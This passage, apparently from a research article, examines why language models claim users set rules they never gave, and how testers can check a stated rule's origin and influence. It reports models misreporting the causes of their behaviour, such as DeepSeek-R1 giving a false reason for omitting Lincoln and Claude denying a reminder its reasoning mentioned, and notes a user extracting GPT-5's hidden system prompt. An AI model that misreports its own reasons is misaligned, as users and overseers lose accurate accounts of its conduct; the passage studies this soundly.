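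This explanation also predicts that how often a model invents a rule will depend on how the user reacts. Suppose an experimenter writes two scripted histories with the same five three-bullet answers. In one, the gardener thanks the assistant each time. In the other, the gardener remarks each time that the answer was a bit short, so the pattern is no longer evidence that the user likes the format. If the model is guessing at preferences, it should claim far less often in the second history that the gardener asked for three bullets. Under the other explanations, the gardener's reaction should matter little.

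### Poor access to the causes of behaviour

A model may have no good way to find out why it wrote three bullets. When a user asks, it has to give some reason, and it is likely to say that someone requested three, since people often ask for a particular format.

The idea that models can follow a rule without being able to state it goes back several years. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested it with a set of tasks called ArticulateRules. A model saw short strings of words labelled true or false according to a simple hidden rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". It had to label new strings and then state the rule. On the three rules each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%.

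Sherburn and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further, until it applied ten of the rules with more than 90% accuracy, even on strings designed to trip it up. It could not state any of them in 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct explanations, and it still scored zero on seven of the ten. These are old models, and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that newer ones would do much better. The result mainly shows that applying a rule and stating it are separate abilities.

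Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, found a similar gap between two later models by adapting an experiment on how people learn an artificial language. The models read paragraphs containing nine made-up nouns. Some of the nouns formed the plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own irregular ending. The models then gave plurals for new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked them how they had decided. They ran each model 15 times on each mix of nouns.

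| Model | Regular and irregular nouns | Share of new plurals with "-ka" | Runs that noticed a regular pattern | Runs that named "-ka" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 and 4 | 41.7% | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 and 6 | 5.0% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 5 and 4 | 75.6% | at least 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 3 and 6 | 56.7% | at least 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

With five regular nouns, GPT-4o used "-ka" for about two in five new words and never identified it as the regular ending. The reports from o3-mini were better, and in the harder condition it tended to use "-ka" more in the runs where it named that ending. In a second experiment, on word order, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence as ungrammatical. In some runs it reported that it had no general rule and had accepted only sentences matching the examples, which fits what it did, so self-reports are not always wrong.

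None of this quite applies to the gardening assistant, whose pattern is easy to see and describe. The assistant describes the bullets correctly but is wrong about where they came from. Ma and Xu scored whether the model named the pattern in a run, but not where it said the pattern came from.

Models' descriptions of their own standing policies can also differ from their behavior. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests in fresh conversations. A score of 1 would mean that a model always behaved consistently with its stated rules. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.245, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.294, GPT-4.1 0.545 and o4-mini 0.80. Llama claimed to refuse every request in 36 of the 45 categories, yet it refused only 56% of the plainly worded harmful requests. The o4-mini score excludes 13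 categories for which the model gave no testable rule.

The low scores probably make the models' self-knowledge look worse than it is. Most of the requests were reworded versions of a smaller set, and Llama refused only 19% of the reworded versions, so it may sometimes have failed to recognise a request that its rule covered. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the stated rules and describes it as external to the models under test, although it was one of the four. Llama's error is also the opposite of the gardening assistant's, because Llama didn't follow the rule it stated, while the gardening assistant follows its stated rule perfectly.

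Camassa and Shiller's self-prediction test comes closer, because it concerns patterns within a conversation. After the scripted replies, they asked each model to predict whether its next answer would follow the user's instruction or the pattern, and then let it answer. Averaged over 13 models, 83.5% of the predictions were right. But the models followed the pattern in 73.2% of these trials, so always predicting "pattern" would have been right 73.2% of the time without any self-knowledge. The last column of this table gives that baseline for six of the models.

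| Model | Predicted following the instruction | Followed the instruction | Correct predictions | Always predicting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 22.9% | 23.0% | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.6% | 58.0% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.2% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8% | 93.1% | 20.6% | 6.9% |
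| Mean of all 13 | 14.3% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 73.2% |

Gemma-3 12B and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat the baseline. GPT-5.2 did worse than a coin toss. Llama 3.3 70B almost always obeyed the instruction, even though it almost always predicted that it wouldn't.

Even the good scores may overstate how well the models predict their own behaviour, because a prediction can bring about the behaviour it describes. Once the model has written "I will follow the pattern", that sentence is part of its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 41% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 14% after making a prediction. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 10% to 33%.

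The direction of the bias doesn't fit this explanation well. The models overestimated how much the pattern would influence them and underestimated how much the instruction would. A model that invents a rule makes the opposite mistake, crediting an instruction with something that a pattern may have caused. Poor self-knowledge makes invented rules possible, but this test gives no reason to think that it biases models towards them. However, models may make different mistakes when predicting an answer than when explaining a habit.

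A model can also misreport a cause that it has just written down. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1 left Abraham Lincoln out of an answer because of a directive planted in its system prompt. In its reasoning, the model wrote that "The user didn't mention anything about excluding Lincoln" and traced the omission to a private note. When the researchers asked why Lincoln was missing, it instead gave reasons a historian might give. The system prompt had told the model that its reasoning was private, so it may have been keeping that reasoning confidential. Poor access to the cause can't explain the misreport either way, because the model had correctly identified the source in its reasoning.

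An experimenter could test for poor access by using real requests as well as imaginary ones. Suppose the gardener did write "Three bullets per answer, please." If the model can't trace its own behaviour, it should sometimes overlook this request when asked why it uses bullets, and answer that bullets are easier to read. It should still be able to quote the request when asked what the gardener said about format, since that takes only reading. If the model failed the first question but passed the second, the result would be hard to explain in any other way.

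### Loss of the source

People often remember a remark and forget who made it. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this ability in six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

The models worked through pairs of words. In half the pairs, the experimenters supplied both words and the model repeated the second. In the other half, the model came up with the second word itself. It then had to say whether each second word had come from outside or from itself. When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked only after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, they were right about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. In 376 of 400 runs, one version of Gemma 3 said that all of its own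 words had come from outside.

Most of the models made this error mainly because they tended to answer "external", rather than because they confused particular words. They could hardly tell supplied words from their own. Only Llama 3.3 70B separated the two well. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right removed the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of words, but partly by making them worse on the supplied words, and accuracy on both ended up near 57%. In the delayed test, a model's confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. People given similar word pairs also tend to mistake words they made up for words they were shown.

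This is the best evidence that a model may attribute its own words to the user in an ordinary conversation with no faulty labels. But it may be flawed, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the default setting of the software that ran the models. If the longer runs exceeded that length, the earliest pairs would have dropped out, and the models would have been guessing about text they could no longer read.

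Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker of a passage largely by its style, even when the passage is labeled as someone else's. Dwyer's cases fit this well, because "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write.

Losing track of who said a sentence can explain why a model attributes it to the wrong speaker, but the gardening conversation, with its three bullets about slugs, contains no sentence about format to misattribute. The explanation would apply if the assistant had announced its format, with a remark such as "I'll keep this to three points". A model that reasons before it answers might also write such a plan in its reasoning, and some software keeps earlier reasoning in the context. If the context contains no such sentence, the reported rule would need a different explanation.

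That suggests adding an announcement to one of the scripted answers and varying only its style. In one version the assistant writes, "I'll keep each answer to three points." In the other it writes, "Three points each, please." Both are the assistant's words and give the same information about format. If models lose track of who wrote a sentence and judge by its style, they should say the user asked for three points more often after the second version than after the first, and rarely when there is no announcement.

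### A question that takes rules for granted

The gardener's question, "What rules are you following when you write these answers?", assumes that there are rules. A model that accepts this assumption needs something to report as a rule, and the bullets are already in the conversation.

Coding requests that mention nonexistent software show how strong such an assumption can be. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests that each contained something false or impossible. When a request named a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package, the models made up code for it 94% of the time. Misspelling a real package's name led to fabrication only 14% of the time. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. If the same holds for invented rules, the user's wording could matter more than the choice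 of model.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted unsupported premises only when they could use them to solve the task, even though the unusable premises were equally coherent. "You have format rules" is a usable premise in this sense because the earlier replies supply a rule to report. A question about rules on Latin plant names would give the model less material for an answer, unless the earlier replies happened to treat those names consistently.

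Another experiment points the other way. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) filled the contexts of five models with up to 512,000 tokens of facts about an invented world, then asked about details that the text never gave. No model made anything up in 5,760 such questions. When a question contained a false premise, the models went along with it at most 8.3% of the time in any condition. As the text approached the maximum length a model could handle, some models began refusing to answer, but they still didn't fabricate.

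Eliav's questions only require the model to look up a fact, so "the text doesn't say" is a complete answer if the fact isn't there. But a programmer wants code, and a model that admits the package doesn't exist fails to deliver it. A question about rules looks more like Eliav's, because the model only has to search the conversation. However, Eliav's made-up names and numbers left nothing in the text that could pass for the missing fact. The gardening conversation is full of bullets, which the model could mistake for a sign of a rule.

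The assumption also explains only half of the error. The question "What rules are you following?" implies that rules exist, but not that the user set them. A model could fully answer it with "I've been keeping to three bullets." If the model says "You asked me to," something else must have led it to attribute the rule to the user, whether a guess about the user's wishes or a confusion over who said what. "What format rules did I give you?" is different because it already implies that the user set the rules.

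This explanation is the easiest to test, because the experimenter can keep the conversation the same and change only the final question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) offers a template, with wordings that range from neutral requests for information to ones that treat a claim as established. For the gardener, the neutral question might be "Has anyone set a format for your answers?" and the loaded one "Which format did I tell you to use?" If the wording causes the error, invented rules should be rare after the first question and common after the second. If the model has instead lost track of where a sentence came from, it should make the error after both.

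## How can one check whether a rule the model states came from the prompt?

A tester with the full context can search it for words that state the reported rule. This search, the origin check, shows whether anyone gave the model the rule, but not whether the rule affected its replies. To find that out, the tester has to change the context and run the model again, which is the influence test.

### The origin check

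There seems to be no standard procedure for checking a model's account of its own rules, but these five steps would cover it.

1. Save the full context. This means the exact input that the software sent to the model, with the label that shows who wrote each message, and not just the conversation on the screen.
2. Ask for the rules in neutral words, such as "Has anyone given you rules for how you write these answers? If so, list them and say who gave each one." The wording has to leave room for "no". It's best to ask in a copy of the conversation, so that the question and its answer can't change later replies.
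3. Split the answer into single claims, each with one rule and the person who supposedly gave it.
4. For each claim, find the words that state the rule and note who wrote them.
5. Decide whether the rule was stated, implied, inferred from a pattern or unsupported, and compare that with what the model said about it.

The gardening assistant replied, "You asked me to use three bullets and to finish with a question." Suppose the gardener had in fact written, "End with a question so I know what to ask next," but had not mentioned bullets. The assistant would then have reported one real rule and one invented one. A tester who scored the whole sentence as true or false would be wrong about one of them, which is why the two claims need to be split and scored separately.

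A keyword search is a good start on the fourth step, but it can return irrelevant matches and miss real instructions. Searching for "three" might turn up "Here are three ways to deter slugs", which is from one of the assistant's own answers and isn't an instruction. The same search would miss "Just the main points, please, no more than a trio." Someone therefore has to read the context, or at least every message from the user and the developer.

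### Scoring a list of rules

Real system prompts often contain many rules, so a tester also needs a score for a whole list. *PRISM* defines two measures that fit. Coverage is the share of the true instructions that the reported list recovers, and the hallucination rate is the share of reported instructions that match no true one:

coverage = true instructions with a match in the reported list ÷ all true instructions

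hallucination rate = reported instructions without a match ÷ all reported instructions

The lists of reported items and true instructions can differ in length, and one reported item can cover two true instructions. A model that reports nothing scores 0 on both hallucination rate and coverage, so a low hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the coverage score.

These measures come from *PRISM*, where they were used for a different task. The method records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes the last 128 tokens of a reply. A trained add-on then turns those numbers into a bulleted list of instructions, without asking the model about its rules. On 1,000 test prompts, the lists had an average coverage of 0.77 and a hallucination rate of 0.02. Both measures can also be calculated for a list that a model writes when asked, but *PRISM*'s scores don't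 show how accurate such self-reports are.

Suppose the gardening assistant's developer put four rules in the system prompt: never recommend chemical pesticides, don't discuss prices, keep a friendly tone, and ask where the user lives before giving advice on frost. Nobody has mentioned format, but each answer has three bullets. The assistant then reports five rules.

| Reported rule | Words that state it | Strict count | *PRISM*'s rubric |
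|---|---|---|---|
| No chemical pesticides | In the system prompt | Match | Grounded |
| No discussion of prices | In the system prompt | Match | Grounded |
| Friendly tone | In the system prompt | Match | Grounded |
| Three bullets per answer | None, but the answers have three bullets | No match | Grounded |
| No Latin plant names | None, and the answers are full of them | No match | Hallucinated |

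The assistant recovered three of the four true rules and missed the one about frost, so coverage is 0.75. Two of the five rules it reported don't match any true rule, so the hallucination rate is 0.40.

The rubric in *PRISM* gives a lower figure. A language model judges a reported instruction to be grounded if a constraint of the same type, such as a length limit or a format, appears in the list of true instructions, the prompt or the model's reply. The bullet rule passes because of the visible bullets. Only the rule about Latin names still counts as hallucinated, so the rate falls to 1/5, or 0.20.

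The rubric therefore catches the false rule that any gardener could spot but passes the invented one. It would even pass "You asked for five bullets". The judge ignores wrong values as long as the type of constraint is right, on the grounds that a wrong value already lowers coverage. But if the prompt has no instruction about bullets, inventing one doesn't lower coverage, so neither measure records the error.

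This leniency suits the method's original purpose, which is to reveal whatever a model is trying to do, including goals it picked up from the context. The list of true instructions may be incomplete, and a judge that accepted only listed instructions would mark the method down for finding real constraints that the list had missed. The researchers concede that their rubric can be too lenient toward "plausible rationalizations inferred from the response", and an invented rule can be one of these.

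One of their comparisons suggests how much the judge can miss. They showed GPT-5.5 only a model's reply, without the activations, and had it list the instructions behind the reply. Its hallucination rate was 0.000, but on simple prompts with a single task, its lists were far too long. The scoring deducts 0.15 points for each item beyond one and a half times the true number, and GPT-5.5 lost about 0.52 points on average, or three to four surplus items per list. Some of these may have repeated a true instruction in other words. Even so, GPT-5.5 was inferring the instructions from the reply, and the judge counted practically none of its guesses as hallucinated.

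An origin check needs a stricter standard. Only a stated rule should count as a match, and the model's own replies should never count. The tester has to score the source separately because neither measure covers it. For example, "You told me not to discuss prices" matches a real rule, but the developer wrote it and the user may never have seen it. The tester should exclude honest inferences from the calculation because they don't report an instruction.

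### The influence test

A rule can be in the context and still have no effect. If a model always writes three bullets and a user asks for three, "I use three bullets because you asked" gives the wrong reason, since the model would have written three anyway.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell if their answers depended on information they were given. They gave a model a trivia question and information that pointed to one answer, such as the user's remark, "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to answer and then add a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers also ran the question four times without the added information.

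They called the remark influential if the model originally gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four reruns did. They called it non-influential if the model hadn't originally given that answer, or if at least three reruns did. They left out cases where exactly two reruns gave it.

The main score, balanced accuracy, averages how often the model credits information that mattered and how often it refrains from crediting information that didn't. A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user or never does.

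In October 2026, the researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions that included suggestions from users. None scored above 0.66. Nine of them credited the suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 10%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 65% of those that hadn't. Most of these models left out a real influence far more often than they claimed a false one, which is the opposite of the gardening assistant's error.

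Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to do better, using each model's own responses with only the final line changed to match the reruns. The table shows balanced accuracy on suggestions from users.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

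Learning to write the extra line didn't cause the gain. When the researchers shuffled the lines among the training examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50. The untrained model reached at most 0.56 when instructed to name only information that had changed the answer. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B to admit the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final answer stayed at 0.50. Because the two can differ, a tester should decide in advance whether to score the reasoning or the final answer.

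The trained models still often wrongly reported that a user's suggestion had influenced their answer when the two merely matched. When a user suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses, Qwen3-8B gave that answer and credited the user, adding, "I would not have given this answer without it." Yet it gave the same answer in all four reruns without the suggestion. In 48 of the 50 such false credits the researchers examined, the model would have given the same answer anyway. Similarly, a model that writes bullets by default may attribute them to a request for bullets in the prompt.

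The training worked worst on system prompts, where many rules appear. It had covered suggestions from users, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement partly carried over to tags attached to the question and to users who claimed to be experts, neither of which the training had covered. It didn't carry over to notes in the system prompt, such as "Answer key for this session (for grading only)" followed by an answer, where the score only rose from 0.62 to 0.63.

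Zhou and colleagues tested two ways their wording might have kept the model from crediting the notes. Their instruction had mentioned information from the user, documents or passages, so the model could have read it as excluding the system prompt. When they added the system prompt to that list, the trained model still credited only 34% to 37% of the notes that had changed its answer. The words "for grading only" might also have discouraged the model from mentioning the key, so they tried a neutral note that simply gave the answer. The model followed this note almost every time, even when the note was wrong, and credited it in 2% of the cases where it changed the answer.

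The failure may still come from a gap in the training, which didn't include system-prompt notes. Not all models share it, either. Without any of this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged 92% of the answer keys that had influenced it, while GPT-5 acknowledged none, although it had only eight such cases. The notes also contained facts rather than rules, so the figures for rules could differ. But for now, a developer who wants to know whether a line in the system prompt has any effect would do better to delete it and rerun the model than to ask the model.

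### Testing a format

The influence test is harder to apply to a long conversation than to a trivia question. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it requires the tester to remove something without changing the task, which is easy with a user's suggestion but not with a system prompt or the conversation history. Deleting the gardening assistant's five answers would leave five unanswered questions in the context. A better test is to rewrite the answers as paragraphs with the same advice and see whether the sixth answer still has three bullets.

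The tester should decide beforehand what counts as the same format, using a clear criterion such as "exactly three bullets" rather than a vague one such as "similar layout". Each version needs several runs because the model's output varies. Four runs may be enough to detect a strong effect, but detecting a pattern that raises the chance of three bullets from, say, 50% to 70% would take far more.

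Overlapping causes are a bigger problem. Suppose that the gardener asked for three bullets at the start and that five three-bullet answers followed. Deleting only the request may change nothing because the model can follow the pattern in its earlier answers, and reformatting only those answers may change nothing because the request is still there. A tester who ran just these two tests would conclude that neither the request nor the pattern mattered. Only removing both would reveal their effect. If the model still wrote three bullets, the likely source would be its training.

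The origin check and the influence test can be crossed, with a different accurate answer in each case.

| | Removing it changes the format | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for three bullets | "You asked for three bullets, so I used them." | "You asked for three bullets, but I'd probably have used them anyway." |
| Only the earlier answers show three bullets | "My earlier answers had three bullets, so I carried on that way." | "Nobody asked for bullets. They may just be my default." |

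"You asked for three bullets" is true everywhere in the upper row and false everywhere in the lower one, whatever the influence test shows.

This also limits what the scores from Zhou and colleagues can show about invented rules. Every suggestion, passage and note they scored was in the context, so their test covers only the upper row. A model could in principle get a perfect score and still tell the gardener about a request that was never made.

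### Paraphrase, judges and leading questions

Finding the words that state the rule, as the origin check requires, often takes judgement. If the developer wrote "Be brief" and the model reports "I have to stay under 100 words," the model has reported a real rule but added the number. *PRISM* gives half points in such cases when it scores coverage. Its judge gives 1 if the report names the specific constraint, 0.5 if it is vague or gets a detail wrong, and 0 if it misses the instruction. For a prohibition such as "Don't mention prices", a report that mentions prices without saying they are off limits gets at most 0.5. An origin check could use the same scale and list the 100-word limit as a separate claim that nobody stated.

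Implied rules are hard to classify under either measure. Suppose the gardener mentions a slide with room for three points and the assistant reports, "You want three bullets." Calling this a match hides the inference, but the prompt supports the rule too well to call it a hallucination. It seems best to count implied rules separately and record the sentence that supports each one, so that other people can dispute the classification.

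People will disagree about whether a reported rule came from the prompt. To calibrate the *PRISM* judge, two people independently labelled the same reports. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on whether a report covered a true instruction, but only 0.53 on whether a reported instruction was hallucinated. The researchers then rewrote the guidelines to separate unsupported additions from paraphrases and implied constraints, and the two people reached 0.75 on a new set of 113 reported instructions.

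The judge model was even less reliable. Its agreement with the labels that the two people had settled on was 0.44 at first and 0.705 after the researchers revised its prompt, just above the 0.70 they required. When they later had GPT-5.5 score the same lists, its agreement with the human labels was somewhat higher, at 0.76, and the method's hallucination rate came out at 0.051 instead of 0.020. Changing the judge can thus more than double the measured hallucination rate. Comparisons between models are safer than the rates themselves, provided that the same judge scores all of them.

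Judges can also overlook a wrong source, which is the error that matters most here. When Zhou and colleagues had two people check their judge on 87 statements, one of the two disagreed with it five times. In three of those cases, the statement named the right information but the wrong source. One statement, for example, credited "the user" with an answer key that came from the system prompt. The judge's acceptance of that statement did no harm in a test of whether models notice an influence, but the statement should fail a check of where a rule came from.

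A loaded question such as "Which format did I tell you to use?" may also produce a false answer by itself. A follow-up such as "Please quote the sentence that gave you this rule" assumes that such a sentence exists, but the tester can easily expose a made-up quotation by searching the saved context for the exact words. A sensible order would be to ask a neutral question first, record the answer, and then ask for the quotation in a separate copy of the conversation.

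### Text the tester can't see

These checks assume that the tester has the full context, but testers of commercial models often don't. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, describes a way to detect missing text. On August 15, 2025, Willison used OpenAI's developer interface to send GPT-5 the message "current date" with no system prompt. It gave the correct date, and did so in French when Willison added the system prompt "speak french". A model can't learn today's date from its training, so the date must have come from something in the context that Willison hadn't supplied.

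Another user got GPT-5 to reveal what appeared to be the hidden text. It included the date and set the "desired oververbosity" of the answer to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which the model was to treat as a default that users and developers could change. Willison couldn't confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate, because similar prompts had leaked before. When asked about its oververbosity settings, GPT-5 replied that they were "about 3/10".

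That reply is weaker evidence than the date, because the question implied that there was a setting, and a model that tends to write short answers might have picked a low number even if its prompt contained no setting. But the question didn't mention a ten-point scale, and GPT-5 used one.

Some of the hidden text was reportedly about formatting. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a passage telling GPT-5 to avoid heavy formatting unless someone asks for it, but that "Bullet lists are acceptable." A later thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, reports similar text for GPT-5.2, including an instruction not to start with phrases such as "Great question".

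If the gardening assistant ran on such a model and reported, "My instructions say to avoid tables," it would be right, but the developer would find nothing about tables in the system prompt. The tester therefore needs another verdict, "unresolved", for any rule that could have come from text that nobody outside the company can read. The permission to use bullet lists wouldn't make "You asked for three bullets" true, because it isn't a request, gives no number, and didn't come from the user.

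A user can check some stated rules against published prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a documentation page, gives the full system prompt that this model receives in Anthropic's chat apps. The prompt includes instructions to avoid bullet points in ordinary conversation and to ask at most one question per reply, so if Claude says it has instructions about bullets, the user can look them up. The page has three versions, dated April 16, October 30 and November 9, 2026, and the user needs the one that was in force at the time. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its agent for office work.

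Even a published prompt may not be the whole context. Anthropic says it can also send Claude reminders during a conversation, and the page lists their names but not their text. One of them, the "long_conversation_reminder", helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, and Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message. If such a reminder contained a rule about format, Claude might read the rule as part of what the user wrote and report, "You asked me to." The user would find no such request in the chat and would reasonably suspect that Claude had invented the rule, when it actually came from Anthropic's reminder.

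It can be hard to determine whether a stated rule came from the prompt, as a case from May 2026 shows. In *The first rule of ethics reminders*, a tester describes sending Claude Opus 4.7 the question "How are you?" spelled backwards. Claude's visible reasoning included "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically." When the tester asked about this, Claude denied that the reminder existed. Shown a screenshot of its own reasoning, it first played along and then suggested that it had hallucinated. In a later session, its reasoning indicated that the reminder included an instruction not to let users know about it. The chat ended soon afterwards, and the tester's further attempts went to an older model.

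The tester names confabulation as the main alternative explanation and hasn't ruled it out. The tester used one account for all the sessions, ran no controlled comparison, and kept asking about the same thing in the same way. A planned control, asking about a "reversed text reminder" that almost certainly doesn't exist, failed because the older model took over. But the tester was struck that Claude had mentioned the ethics reminder before anyone asked about it.

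The published prompt may explain that. The version from April 16 already includes "ethics_reminder" in its list of reminders that Anthropic may send, so Claude didn't have to invent the name. This doesn't show that Anthropic sent a reminder in that chat. Claude might have received one, or it might have read in its system prompt that such reminders exist, noticed the odd message and guessed that it had triggered one, which would fit the word "seems".

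An origin check therefore gives different results for different parts of the story. The published prompt mentions ethics reminders, but it's unclear whether one arrived in that conversation. It's also unclear whether the model was ordered to keep the reminder secret. The published passage on reminders contains no such order, but the text of the reminder itself isn't public.

A developer could test the influence of the published list of reminders by sending the backwards question many times, with and without the list in the system prompt. If Claude mentioned an ethics reminder only when the list was there, the idea probably came from the list. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because Anthropic might also add text in the developer interface.

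Testers can avoid most of these problems by running an open model on their own computers and saving every token that goes into it. However, models small enough to run this way may report their rules differently from the much larger models that most people use.

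## Why do invented rules spoil tests of whether a model tracks its instructions?

To test whether a model keeps track of its instructions, researchers usually check whether its replies still obey a rule several turns after the user gave it, or ask the model to restate the rule. A model can pass both tests without using the original instruction, as long as its earlier replies follow the rule.

Suppose the gardener opens with "Three bullets per answer, please", and the assistant obeys. By the twentieth question, the context contains the request and nineteen answers that follow it, so the assistant can write three more bullets by copying the layout of those answers. If a tester asks what format the gardener wanted, the assistant can infer "You asked for three bullets" from the same answers, and the tester will mark this correct because it matches the real request. But the assistant might have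 said the same thing if the gardener had never mentioned bullets, and neither checking its format nor asking it about the request would reveal that.

A maze experiment by Wan and colleagues shows that an early pattern can continue after the text that started it is gone. They gave agents one of two scripted openings, either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or a loop (right, left, right, left). The software soon dropped those moves from the context, yet the choice of opening still affected the final scores. Each move probably led the agent to continue the pattern in the next, although a poor start can also lower its score in other ways.

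### Compliance that doesn't depend on the rule

In a hypothetical test, a model writes three bullets in 95% of conversations where the user has asked for them and all the earlier replies comply. The tester then deletes the request but keeps the earlier replies, and the model still writes three bullets 90% of the time. With those replies in place, the request raises the rate by only 5 percentage points, but a benchmark would count the full 95% as instruction following.

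That doesn't mean the model barely reacts to instructions. Suppose the tester also tries a history of answers in mixed formats and gets the results in the right-hand column, which are hypothetical too.

| | Earlier replies have three bullets | Earlier replies have mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the context | 95% | 85% |
| No request | 90% | 20% |

The request raises the rate from 20% to 85% when there is no pattern, but has almost no room to raise it further when there is one. The three-bullet history may also exist only because of the request, if the model wrote those replies in response to it. An ordinary long conversation falls in the left-hand column, where the rule and the habit are hardest to tell apart.

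Deleting the sentence that states a rule also shortens the context and may make the conversation read oddly. To control for this, a tester can replace it with a neutral sentence of similar length, as a placebo. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) measured whether constraints still influenced replies in coding dialogues and used a placebo control to show that even a one-sentence note about a withdrawn rule had a real effect.

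### Recall and false alarms

In a hypothetical test of what the model reports, the user asks for three bullets in 100 conversations and the model complies. The model later reports the request in 90 of them, which looks like 90% recall. In another 100 conversations, the pattern-only controls, the replies have three bullets but nobody has asked for them. The model still reports a request in 60 of these.

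The hit rate is therefore 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.60. The model correctly reports no request in the other 40 controls, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two sets, is:

balanced accuracy = (0.90 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.65

That is not far above the 0.50 that guessing would give.

Another measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to detect something from the willingness to say "yes". The theory treats the model as having some amount of evidence that a rule was stated. The amount varies between conversations and follows a bell curve. The curve for conversations with a real request lies further to the right than the curve for the controls, and the model reports a rule whenever the evidence passes some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

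d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. In the example, d′ is 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. If the model had raised only 5 false alarms in the 100 controls, d′ would be 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93.

| Hypothetical model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
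| Reports many patterns as requests | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 |
| Reports few patterns as requests | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 2.93 |

A benchmark in which every conversation states a rule would give both models 90%.

If the bell-curve assumption holds, d′ stays the same when a model merely becomes more likely to report rules, whereas balanced accuracy can change. But d′ is infinite when either rate is 0 or 1, so testers commonly add 0.5 to each count of reports and 1 to each total number of conversations.

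False alarms also determine how far a developer can trust a reported rule. If half of all conversations contained a real request, 60% of the first model's reports would be true (90 out of 150). If only one in ten did, 1,000 conversations would produce 90 true reports and 540 false ones, so 14% would be true.

A model that honestly infers a rule from the pattern in its replies hasn't raised a false alarm, so the tester has to strictly check the origin of the rule in every report. The lenient rubric in *PRISM* would pass all 60 false alarms because the bullets are visible in the replies.

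The closest thing to a pattern-only control so far uses game logs instead of chats. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models the logs of a simple board game and let them switch on guards, pieces of software that block illegal moves. One guard dealt with breaches of a "special rule". When the logs contained a real breach, the models switched on that guard in all 60 runs, so a test with only real breaches would have given them a perfect score. When every move was legal but some games happened to include a revisited square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited breaches that had not occurred. They never did so when the logs showed no such pattern.

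Eleven of the 15 false alarms came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the 25% rate is a poor guide to models in general. The conditions that prevented false alarms are more informative. The models raised none when they were told that the rule set was complete, and none when the instructions no longer implied that the games contained failures. They also ignored three other patterns, such as moves along one diagonal, that don't resemble a rule of any familiar board game. By analogy, models might easily invent a "three bullets" rule because people so often ask for it. But the models in this test were guessing at the rules of a game and weren't asked what instructions they had been given.

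### DriftBench: models that restate a rule and break it

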